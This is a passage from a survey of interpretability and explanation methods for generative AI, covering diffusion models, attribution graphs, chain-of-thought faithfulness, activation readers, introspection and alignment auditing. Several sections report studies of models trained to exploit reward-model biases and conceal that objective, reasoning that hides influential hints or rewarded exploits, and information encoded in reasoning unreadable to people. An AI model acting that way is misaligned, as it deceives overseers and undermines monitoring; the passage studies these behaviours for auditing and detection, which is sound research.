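Research in 2026 extended the method without removing these limits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied it to Gemma 3, which accepts images, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs. The results on random baselines and single-site patching have made sensible-looking features or a single successful intervention weaker grounds for accepting a circuit. The Dallas result is less affected than most, since several different interventions supported the same route.

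### Inside the text encoder of an image generator

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined the part of an image generator that converts the prompt into vectors. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer of this text encoder, applied its final normalisation and gave them to the diffusion model:

I = Diff(ln_f(hˡ))

Here hˡ is the output of layer l, ln_f is the normalisation and I is the picture. Repeating this at every fourth layer gives a series of pictures that show what the diffusion model can generate from each stage of encoding.

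The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, with four seeds per prompt. In Deep Floyd, single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two correctly coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Both colours often appeared before they were on the right objects. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared by about layer 8, while rare ones mostly appeared only in the top layers. The main results cover only prompts for which every final picture was correct, so they describe how encoding proceeds when it succeeds but don't explain why it fails.

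For "a red car on a snowy road", the series might show red snow before it showed a red car. The encoder may already have linked the colour to the car at the layer that produced the red snow, since the diffusion model learned to draw only from the final layer's vectors and may be unable to read earlier ones. Like a probe, Diffusion Lens shows that another model can extract information from an activation, but Diffusion Lens needs no extra training.

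### When layout and style become fixed

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) saved activations from the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200,000 prompts. They did this at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process and trained separate autoencoders for each point. To name the features the autoencoders learned, they generated more pictures, had vision models outline the objects, and matched each feature to the objects it overlapped.

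They then used the features to predict where each object in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the picture. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas already overlapped by about 26%, although the model's estimate of the picture was still a featureless blur. Some of that overlap could come from common layouts, such as having the main subject in the centre. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the process.

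The researchers also changed activations to see what each stage controls. To move an object, they added its feature directions in one quarter of the canvas and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a direction such as "cartoon" everywhere.

| Stage | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works, but needs a strong change | Alters the layout without producing the style |
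| Middle | Fails, and distorts the picture | Works, and keeps the layout |
| Final | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one attempt to move a book during the middle stage, a teacup in the target area turned into a book while the original book stayed in place. These experiments support a causal claim that the layout predictions alone could not support. However, the early changes had to be strong, which complicates that claim. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses their intervention through the network's skip connections, which carry data directly from early layers to late ones.

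### The denoising step as an extra index

In a left-to-right language model, two numbers identify a residual-stream vector: its layer and its position. A diffusion model recomputes every position at every denoising step, so a researcher also has to specify the step:

- language model: h[layer, position]
- diffusion model: h[layer, position, step]

A claim about a diffusion model, such as "this feature places the car", is incomplete unless it specifies the denoising step. This requirement comes from diffusion rather than from images, so it also applies to diffusion language models and may not apply to autoregressive image generators.

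In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted attribution graphs to this setting. They studied a version of FLUX.1 with four denoising steps, and gave their transcoders the step as an input. Without this input, the transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Across graphs for 20 image features, the text side's share of contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. A graph from the last step could therefore make the prompt seem almost irrelevant, even though the cat was there because of the prompt's effect on earlier steps.

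They also examined why the model tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red, features on the words "stop sign" pushed towards red more strongly than "white" pushed against it. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three others, on eight prompts with 30 seeds each.

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
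|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, but the graph did less damage to the objects. The graph explains only one feature at one layer, position and step. For image features, named features accounted for 46% of the total contribution on average, and error terms for 30%.

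### DreamReader and shared tools

Libraries such as TransformerLens support many of these experiments on language models, but researchers who study image generators have often had to build tools for one component at a time. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers a common toolkit in which the user specifies a module, a denoising step and an operation. It supports locating components by altering them, steering (pushing activations towards a concept), transferring activations between models, and training sparse autoencoders.

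The examples are modest. One used about 1,000 prompt pairs to learn a change that adds spectacles to people and characters. The change worked best in one part of the network for Simba and in another for Jack Sparrow, and it failed on some prompts. For Jack Sparrow, the successful change also lowered the measured match with the prompt from 0.32 to 0.25. This is mainly evidence of control, because being able to add spectacles doesn't explain why the generator left them out. A shared format could still make experiments easier to compare, partly because it requires users to specify the denoising step. Prakash and colleagues themselves describe Diffusion Lens as working across denoising steps, although Toker and colleagues varied the text encoder's layers.

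### When a method is both "mechanistic" and "attribution"

Schneider objected that mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution are different kinds of category. "Mechanistic" describes where a method gets its information, while "attribution" describes what it produces, so a method can be one, both or neither.

| | Returns contribution scores | Returns something else |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for reasons inside the model | Attribution graphs, patching | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
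| Looks for reasons elsewhere | ContextCite, influence functions | OLMoTrace |

Attribution graphs are mechanistic because their reasons are internal features, and they also count as attribution because every arrow has a contribution score. They trace those features back to words in the prompt, as in the path from "Dallas" to "Texas", so their source has two values, the prompt and the internal computation.

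A method that uses a model's internals doesn't always belong in the table's first row. DAAM, for example, uses attention weights, but its source is the prompt. The common heading "feature attribution" can also be confusing. "Feature" there usually means a part of the input, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, but in an attribution graph it means a learned direction inside the network.

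## The explainer and the access it needs

The explainer dimension records whether an explanation comes from the generator itself or from an outside method. Its value is "the generator itself" when the generator that produced the output also writes the explanation, with the same weights and in the same run or conversation. This is the case when a user asks a chatbot why it wrote 1932 and the chatbot answers. Every other explanation comes from an outside method, whether a person, a program or another model carries it out. A researcher who draws an attribution graph, for example, is using an outside method.

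Access describes what information an explainer needs. Self-explanations count as text-only access because anyone who can send the model a prompt can get one. Palikhe and colleagues divide access into internal and external, and their table lists one self-explaining model as internal and another as external, although both write out their reasons. A user can read a self-explanation without the model's weights, even though developers may need them to train the model to explain itself.

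| Access | What it allows for "The bridge opened in 1932." | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Asking for reasons, or editing document A and comparing answers | Any user of a chatbot |
| Output probabilities | Measuring how far the edit lowers the probability of "1932" | Users of open-weight models and of some commercial services |
| Weights and activations | Gradients, patching, attribution graphs | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or the developer's staff for a closed one |
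| Weights, activations and training data | Influence scores, or a search for pages that give the year | Developers, and the public for a few models such as OLMo |

Commercial chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on closed models, so experiments on Claude's activations come from Anthropic and its collaborators, and outsiders can repeat them only on other models. DAAM and other heat maps for pictures also require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't make them for closed image generators.

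Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users may see all of it or only a summary. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, shows all of its reasoning. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. If a second model writes such a summary, that model is an outside explainer with access only to text, and the user can't tell what it left out.

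### Reasoning written before the answer

Suppose the chatbot writes, "The history page gives 1932, and the visitor guide has no date," and then answers. It is tempting to treat the first sentence as the reason for the second because it came first. That inference needs five premises:

1. The chatbot wrote the reasoning before the answer.
2. The answer could depend on the reasoning, because the model computes each token from all the earlier ones.
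3. The answer did depend on it.
4. The reasoning mentions everything that had much effect on the answer.
5. The words play the role in the model's computation that a reader would expect from their meaning.

The first two premises hold for any left-to-right model whose full reasoning is visible. The third can fail if the model's activations already favour "1932" before the reasoning begins. Researchers test this premise by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect of the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. He also cites Roger and Greenblatt, who cast doubt on the fifth premise by showing that models can encode information in reasoning text in a way that people can't read.

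*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would naturally have assumed that 491 came from the tool. An attribution graph showed that the model had computed a number ending in 91 while processing the question, and that this number outweighed the tool's result.

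### What happens when researchers plant a hint

Most experiments on self-explanation test the fourth premise by adding a known cause to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the answer options in example questions so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to pick (A) on new questions and give other reasons for the choice. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

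Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. According to Young, training that rewarded right answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

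Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer chosen at random.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to the one it points to.
4. For those cases only, have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

The score is the share of influential hints that the reasoning credits. Suppose a model answers 1932 without a hint but 1923 when the prompt includes a professor's opinion. Its reasoning counts as unfaithful if it discusses only the shape of the bridge's arches. The reasoning credited the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. Scores for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

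| Hint | What the prompt adds | Share credited in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The grading program expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

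These percentages depend heavily on what counts as crediting a hint. Young's second procedure accepted any match for phrases about what the professor said or believed, and used a panel of models only for the remaining cases. This raised the result for the sycophancy hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge often did not classify the answer as relying on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion. He also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have switched for unrelated reasons. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would have been accurate.

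A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, which may have left little room for justification. Either way, if a company hides the reasoning, its users see only the final answer, which is much less likely to mention the hint.

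*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a more recent experiment without planted hints, studied tasks in which a model should represent a source faithfully, and examined the reasoning when the output departed from the source. For sources in its "opposing" category, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts argued that the source was misinformation before an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from it without comment. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning texts classed as faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes Claude's pattern as dangerous because a monitor who hasn't seen the instruction would find the reasoning responsible. Claude's text is still a better explanation than GPT-4o's, because it gives a plausible cause for the departure.

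The newest models Young tested date from early 2026. Even within one family, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15 points below the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so these rates shouldn't be applied to newer models without retesting.

### When the task needs the reasoning

Defenders of chain-of-thought reply that hints make an unfair test. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its answer needn't depend on its written reasoning. But a model that can't multiply 48,317 by 90,264 in one pass has to write out partial results, and the final digits depend on them. A researcher can check this dependence by changing a digit in one partial result and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

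This reply is convincing for the third premise and fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that dependence varies by task, but it is less convincing for the fourth. In a long physics problem, a model might use a professor's hint to decide whether a doubtful term is positive or negative, then write out every later step correctly. The answer would depend on all those steps, but the reasoning would omit the hint.

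Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, claim more modestly that incomplete reasoning can still be very informative for monitoring. One revealing sentence may be enough to detect misconduct, but explaining why the model answered 1932 requires identifying the main cause. Chain-of-thought is also poorly suited to the bridge question, because a model can copy a year from a document without writing out any reasoning.

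### Where a self-explanation comes from

Suppose the user asks for a reason after the chatbot has answered. The chatbot could arrive at the same sentence in three ways. It could base its explanation on the conversation, as any reader could, and point to the year in document A. It could imitate explanations in its training data. Or it could use information from the activations that produced "1932", since attention makes parts of them available to later tokens.

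In this classification, the source of that sentence is the supplied documents, because it credits document A, as a citation would. But this value doesn't show which route the chatbot used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example in which the route was clearly not an examination of the computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. But its attribution graph showed one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit.

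Training can also change a model's self-explanation without changing the behaviour it explains. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned, for example, to add odds after a percentage, such as "1:28" after "3.5%". When a user asked about this, the model correctly attributed it to biases in its reward models. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective of exploiting these biases. Asked the same question, the retrained model described the odds as "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

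Even the correct explanation may not have come from the model's activations. The researchers had trained the model on documents that described these biases, so it could have matched its habit to a description it had learned. A later project, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), allows a better comparison because it trained some language models on documents about their hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and others only on examples of those behaviours. Before any training in concealment, the first group revealed the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the second on about 9%. The 9% is better evidence of some self-knowledge, because those models had no description to repeat. After the stronger form of concealment training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

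### What an image generator can offer

A diffusion model that outputs only pictures can't explain them in words. If a user asks a chatbot why a generated picture of a red car includes pine trees, and supplies the picture and its prompt, the chatbot is an outside method with access to the prompt and the image. It is still an outside method if the same company sells both products.

Some systems write text before they draw, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Images 2.0 is one of them. The text might specify an old hatchback and a row of pines. If a single network writes the text and draws the picture, the text is a self-explanation and needs the same five premises as chain-of-thought. If a language model passes its text to a separate diffusion model, the text is that model's prompt, and an explanation that cites it comes from outside the diffusion model.

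In both cases, a researcher with enough control can test the text by deleting the mention of pines and keeping the same starting noise. But a pink tint in the snow would remain unexplained if the text never mentioned it.

### Models that read activations

Outside methods can look for causes that a model's reasoning omits. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words the computation behind each reasoning token, layer by layer. They train a classifier on features of these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning.

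Other researchers train a language model to interpret activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and train it to answer questions about the original's activations. For the bridge answer, it would work like this:

1. Run the chatbot on the prompt and save its activations at "opened in".
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What year comes next?"
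3. In an early layer of the oracle, add each saved activation v to the vector h at a placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

4. Read the oracle's answer.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words. The researchers then applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions of the original models. In one test, the fine-tuned models gave clues to a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

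An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations, which would reveal nothing about the rest of the computation. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The correct answers used information that was not in the prompt. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles give no reliable sign of which answers are guesses.

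Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a model explaining its own activations, because the oracle and the original share a base. Here it counts as an outside method because the oracle's weights have changed, researchers choose which activations it receives, and it can name a secret that the original model was trained to withhold. The shared base may still help, since Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. A copy with no further training that reads inserted activations is also an outside method, because it writes its explanation in a separate run.

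#### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and a leading question can prompt a plausible guess. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need one. They use two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

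‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not reward sentences for being true or even readable. The texts are readable largely because training began with summaries written by another Claude model. The texts often contain false details. For example, the text for a passage about a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

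One experiment tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected the output. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, so the description of the reward was at least partly faithful. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to recur on Anthropic's public service.

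The autoencoders also produced text about being tested when the model's own output contained none. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced these readings, which is some evidence that they are accurate. They don't by themselves disprove the fourth premise, because a suspicion that doesn't affect an answer isn't part of the explanation for that answer.

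### Introspection

Activation readers show that an outside model can extract information from activations. Whether the generator's own explanations use that information requires a different experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes and would change if that state did.
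- This dependence runs through the model's internals, so the model isn't just interpreting its own earlier output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it reports it, so the report isn't just the state turned into words.

To test them, Lindsey added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. For example, he subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters and added the difference during a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Successful trials meet the first three conditions, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

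Another of his experiments is closer to asking a model "Why did you write that?" He inserted the word "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The reply described the word as an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to activations from before the answer, the reply described the word as intentional. The explanation therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the text. The second explanation was false, since Lindsey had written the word himself, so a self-explanation can draw on the model's internal state and still be wrong about the cause.

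*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected thoughts. Some features respond to the injection and suppress other features that promote a default answer of "No". Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one. After post-training, it made no false claims under the standard prompt but missed most injections. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's "No" may therefore reflect how it learned to describe itself more than what is in its activations.

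Detecting a foreign concept is also much simpler than identifying the cause of an answer. A researcher could test the bridge explanation by keeping the text the same but changing the activations so that the year came from the model's training instead of document A, then asking the model why it answered 1932. An introspective explanation should then no longer name document A as the source.

### What access is worth

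In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues compared human investigators with different levels of access to a model. They trained the model on documents about a fictitious study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the responses, did not.

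This suggests access matters, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their results don't show which was more useful.

Experiments with AI investigators can vary access many more times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the same problem in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools that read the model's internals and a search of its training data were both important, but the two overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders had helped in earlier work only when their training data included the documents about biases, so they may have acted as a complicated way to search those documents.

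With natural language autoencoders, agents could find the objective without any training data. The autoencoders were copies of the target, which had learned from the documents, so their weights already contained the relevant knowledge. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those with full access spent most of their time on later stages of training, which didn't include the documents.

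In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator could always chat with the model, and they measured how often it found the behaviour when they gave it one more tool.

| Added tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text, without the chat format | Text | 58.0% |
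| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | Text | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the investigator supplies | Text | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | Activations | 22.3% |

Tools that used activations helped mainly with easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on examples, with the same concealment training, the difference was less than one percentage point. These results come from one AI investigator, and a human expert might get more from the activations.

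The three best tools need only text, but none of them works in an ordinary chat window. They require removing the chat format, sampling the user's side of the conversation or writing the start of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can do all of this, but a commercial service may allow some of it or none. A "text only" label should therefore also list which parts of the text the person using the method must control.

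## Audience and form

The audience dimension records who or what uses an explanation: developers, organisations that deploy the generator, end users, people affected by its output, regulators, or other AI systems. The form dimension records the format in which they receive it. In the earlier deletion test, document A raised the log-odds of "1932" by 4.0 and document B by 0.2. A developer may want those two numbers, while a travel editor may only want a link to the history page.

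### Who the readers are

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) draws on more than 100 publications to list what people want from explanations of AI, and sorts these people into five classes. Later schemes for language models divide people differently, including those in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl et al., 2025) and *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025).

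| Role | Langer and colleagues | Two of the needs they list | Dhar and colleagues | Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the system | Developer | Verification, performance | Developer | Researcher, designer, developer |
| Decides where to use it | Deployer | Acceptance, legal compliance | – | Owner, grouped with regulators |
| Works with its output, such as a doctor | User | Usability, well-judged trust | Operator | Domain expert |
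| Lives with the result, such as a patient | Affected party | Fairness, ethics | Subject | End user |
| Checks or regulates it | Regulator | Trustworthiness, accountability | Validator | Regulator or auditor |

In a paper about explanations for "end users", the term may therefore refer to the doctor or the patient. Grouping owners with regulators is also awkward, because a company defending its chatbot and an official investigating it want different things from the same explanation. None of the three schemes has a category for AI systems that read explanations.

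These needs rest on little evidence. Langer and colleagues list 29 of them and note that most of their sources merely assert that explanations help. They often used common sense to assign needs to classes. For trust, the most popular need, they found two studies with supporting evidence, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive results.

In their model, an explanation method provides information, the information improves a person's understanding, and the understanding helps to satisfy a need. The situation affects the last two steps, so a chart that works in an office may fail in an emergency room. They also distinguish between knowing whether a system has a property and the system actually having it. For example, if an image generator draws nearly every doctor as a man, an explanation may help an auditor see why, but the next picture will probably still show a man.

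Langer and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding by, among other tasks, having them predict what a system will do. A reader who understands that the year in an answer came from document A should predict that changing the year in that document will change the answer. If they say the explanation was clear but predict no change, they have understood less than they think.

### Forms, and what changes between them

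Most explanations of generators take one of five forms. Scores attach numbers to words, documents or internal features. Heat maps show these scores as colours over a picture or text. Examples may be pages from the training data, similar pictures or outputs for altered prompts. Text explanations give reasons in sentences. In a dialogue, the reader can ask follow-up questions and get answers specific to them.

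Some explanations are hard to assign to one form. An attribution graph is a drawing, but it belongs under scores because it gives a contribution score for each arrow. A screen where an illustrator clicks a word to see its heat map is interactive but not a dialogue. Interactivity is simplest to record as a separate yes-or-no property. Dhar and colleagues instead list "interactive" as a fourth form beside numerical, visual and textual, although they describe interactive tools that combine the other three.

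Converting an explanation from one form to another can change its meaning. The sentence "The year came from document A" leaves out document B's small contribution and the chance, about one in four, that the chatbot would have written 1932 without either document. If a second language model turns the scores into that sentence, it may add a reason that the scores don't support. Similarly, when a program scales each heat map to its own brightest point, the map for "a" can look as strong as the map for "red".

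### Matching the form to the reader

Dhar and colleagues propose that designers ask who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. Their example is an imagined hospital model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician who has deep medical knowledge but little time and little knowledge of machine learning, and the hospital can't support heavy computation. Dhar and colleagues choose Shapley-based scores for the individual patient and suggest showing them in a ranked bar chart, since clinicians are used to charts. They point out that this choice leaves out the patient, who has the most at stake.

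The questions are useful, but the answers Dhar and colleagues recommend are tentative and sometimes inconsistent. In their table of forms, they list interactive explanations as best for operators and subjects, but in the text they recommend them for developers, validators and skilled operators. They leave subjects out of the table's row for visual explanations, yet in the text they call these explanations especially powerful for subjects. They present their pairings of methods with readers only as starting points, and any pairing of form and reader remains a guess until someone tests it with such readers.

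A method also probably has no inherent audience. For example, if a DAAM heat map for "red" spreads from a car onto the snow, an illustrator may use it to decide which word to change. A developer may compare it with maps from an earlier version, and an image-recognition program may measure how much of the map falls outside the car. The computation is the same in each case. People also change roles. Dhar and colleagues note that a developer may act as a validator during an audit.

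Audience is a property of each use of a method, though the method limits who can read its explanations. Few people can follow a graph of hundreds of internal features, for example. The phrase "for end users" in a paper's abstract usually describes the hoped-for audience, so an entry in the classification should name both the intended readers and the readers who tested the explanation. Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on graduate students in machine learning, and their results give little indication of how well a travel editor could use them.

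### How explanations changed people's answers

The best evidence on ordinary readers comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail that a chatbot gives for an answer. This detail addresses why the answer is right, not why the model produced it.

Sixteen people first answered three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 13 of the 48 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is small, but the results suggest that dialogue can make people more confident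 in an answer without improving it.

The main experiment had 308 adult participants in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations of these features, one per question. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

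| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy over right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People often agreed with wrong answers shown without explanations or sources, partly because each question was one that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly unaided.

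The explanations helped participants so little in telling right from wrong because they roughly doubled the ratings of Theta's justifications in both cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the justification for a right answer at 5.52 with explanations and 2.58 without, and for a wrong answer at 5.51 with explanations and 2.81 without.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million people out of 430 million, come to about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in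 other ways.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Those who clicked also took about twice as long.

The overall effect depends on how often a chatbot is right. If a is that share, R the rate of agreement with right answers and W the rate with wrong ones, then on yes-or-no questions

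people's accuracy = a · R + (1 − a) · (1 − W)

With the rates in the table, explanations alone lead to more correct answers than bare answers do once the chatbot's accuracy, a, exceeds about 0.29, and to more than sources alone do once it exceeds about 0.75. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, people would answer 72.1% of questions correctly with explanations and 69.2% with sources. Explanations do better at that accuracy because people who agree with the chatbot are usually right, although they catch fewer of its errors than they would with sources. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same for a better chatbot and easier questions, which may not hold.

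### The case for explanations as a check

Kim and colleagues cite several authors who expect explanations to help people spot wrong answers. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. People can't easily judge an answer by itself.
2. An explanation gives them something further to check.
3. What they can check differs between right and wrong answers.
4. They notice the difference and act on it.

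The third premise fails when a model can write an equally good case for either answer. The researchers produced Theta's explanations this way, by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Showing contradictions makes the third premise hold again, but the fourth then fails for many readers. Citing sources also mostly satisfies the third premise, but the fourth fails whenever nobody clicks on them.

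An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose document A wrongly gives a year as 1931, the chatbot copies it, and the explanation correctly traces the year to that document. The explanation helps the reader catch the error only if they open the document and have some way to judge it.

The experiment also can't show how people would respond to faithful explanations. Theta didn't exist, so its explanations didn't describe any real computation. The links came from another service, Perplexity, and supported or contradicted the ChatGPT text beside them without having contributed to it. The experiment does show that plausible text can increase reliance even when it isn't faithful.

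### Explanations for service staff

In 2026, Reinhard, Li and colleagues, in *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, tried several forms on one screen. They held two workshops with customer service experts, one with 13 people and one with 12. They then built a GPT-4-based assistant that answers mobile-phone questions from a collection of 191 help pages and forum posts. It has seven features:

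- links to the sources
- colours that mark important phrases
- similar cases
- suggested further prompts
- missing information that would change the answer
- a confidence score
- a chain of thought

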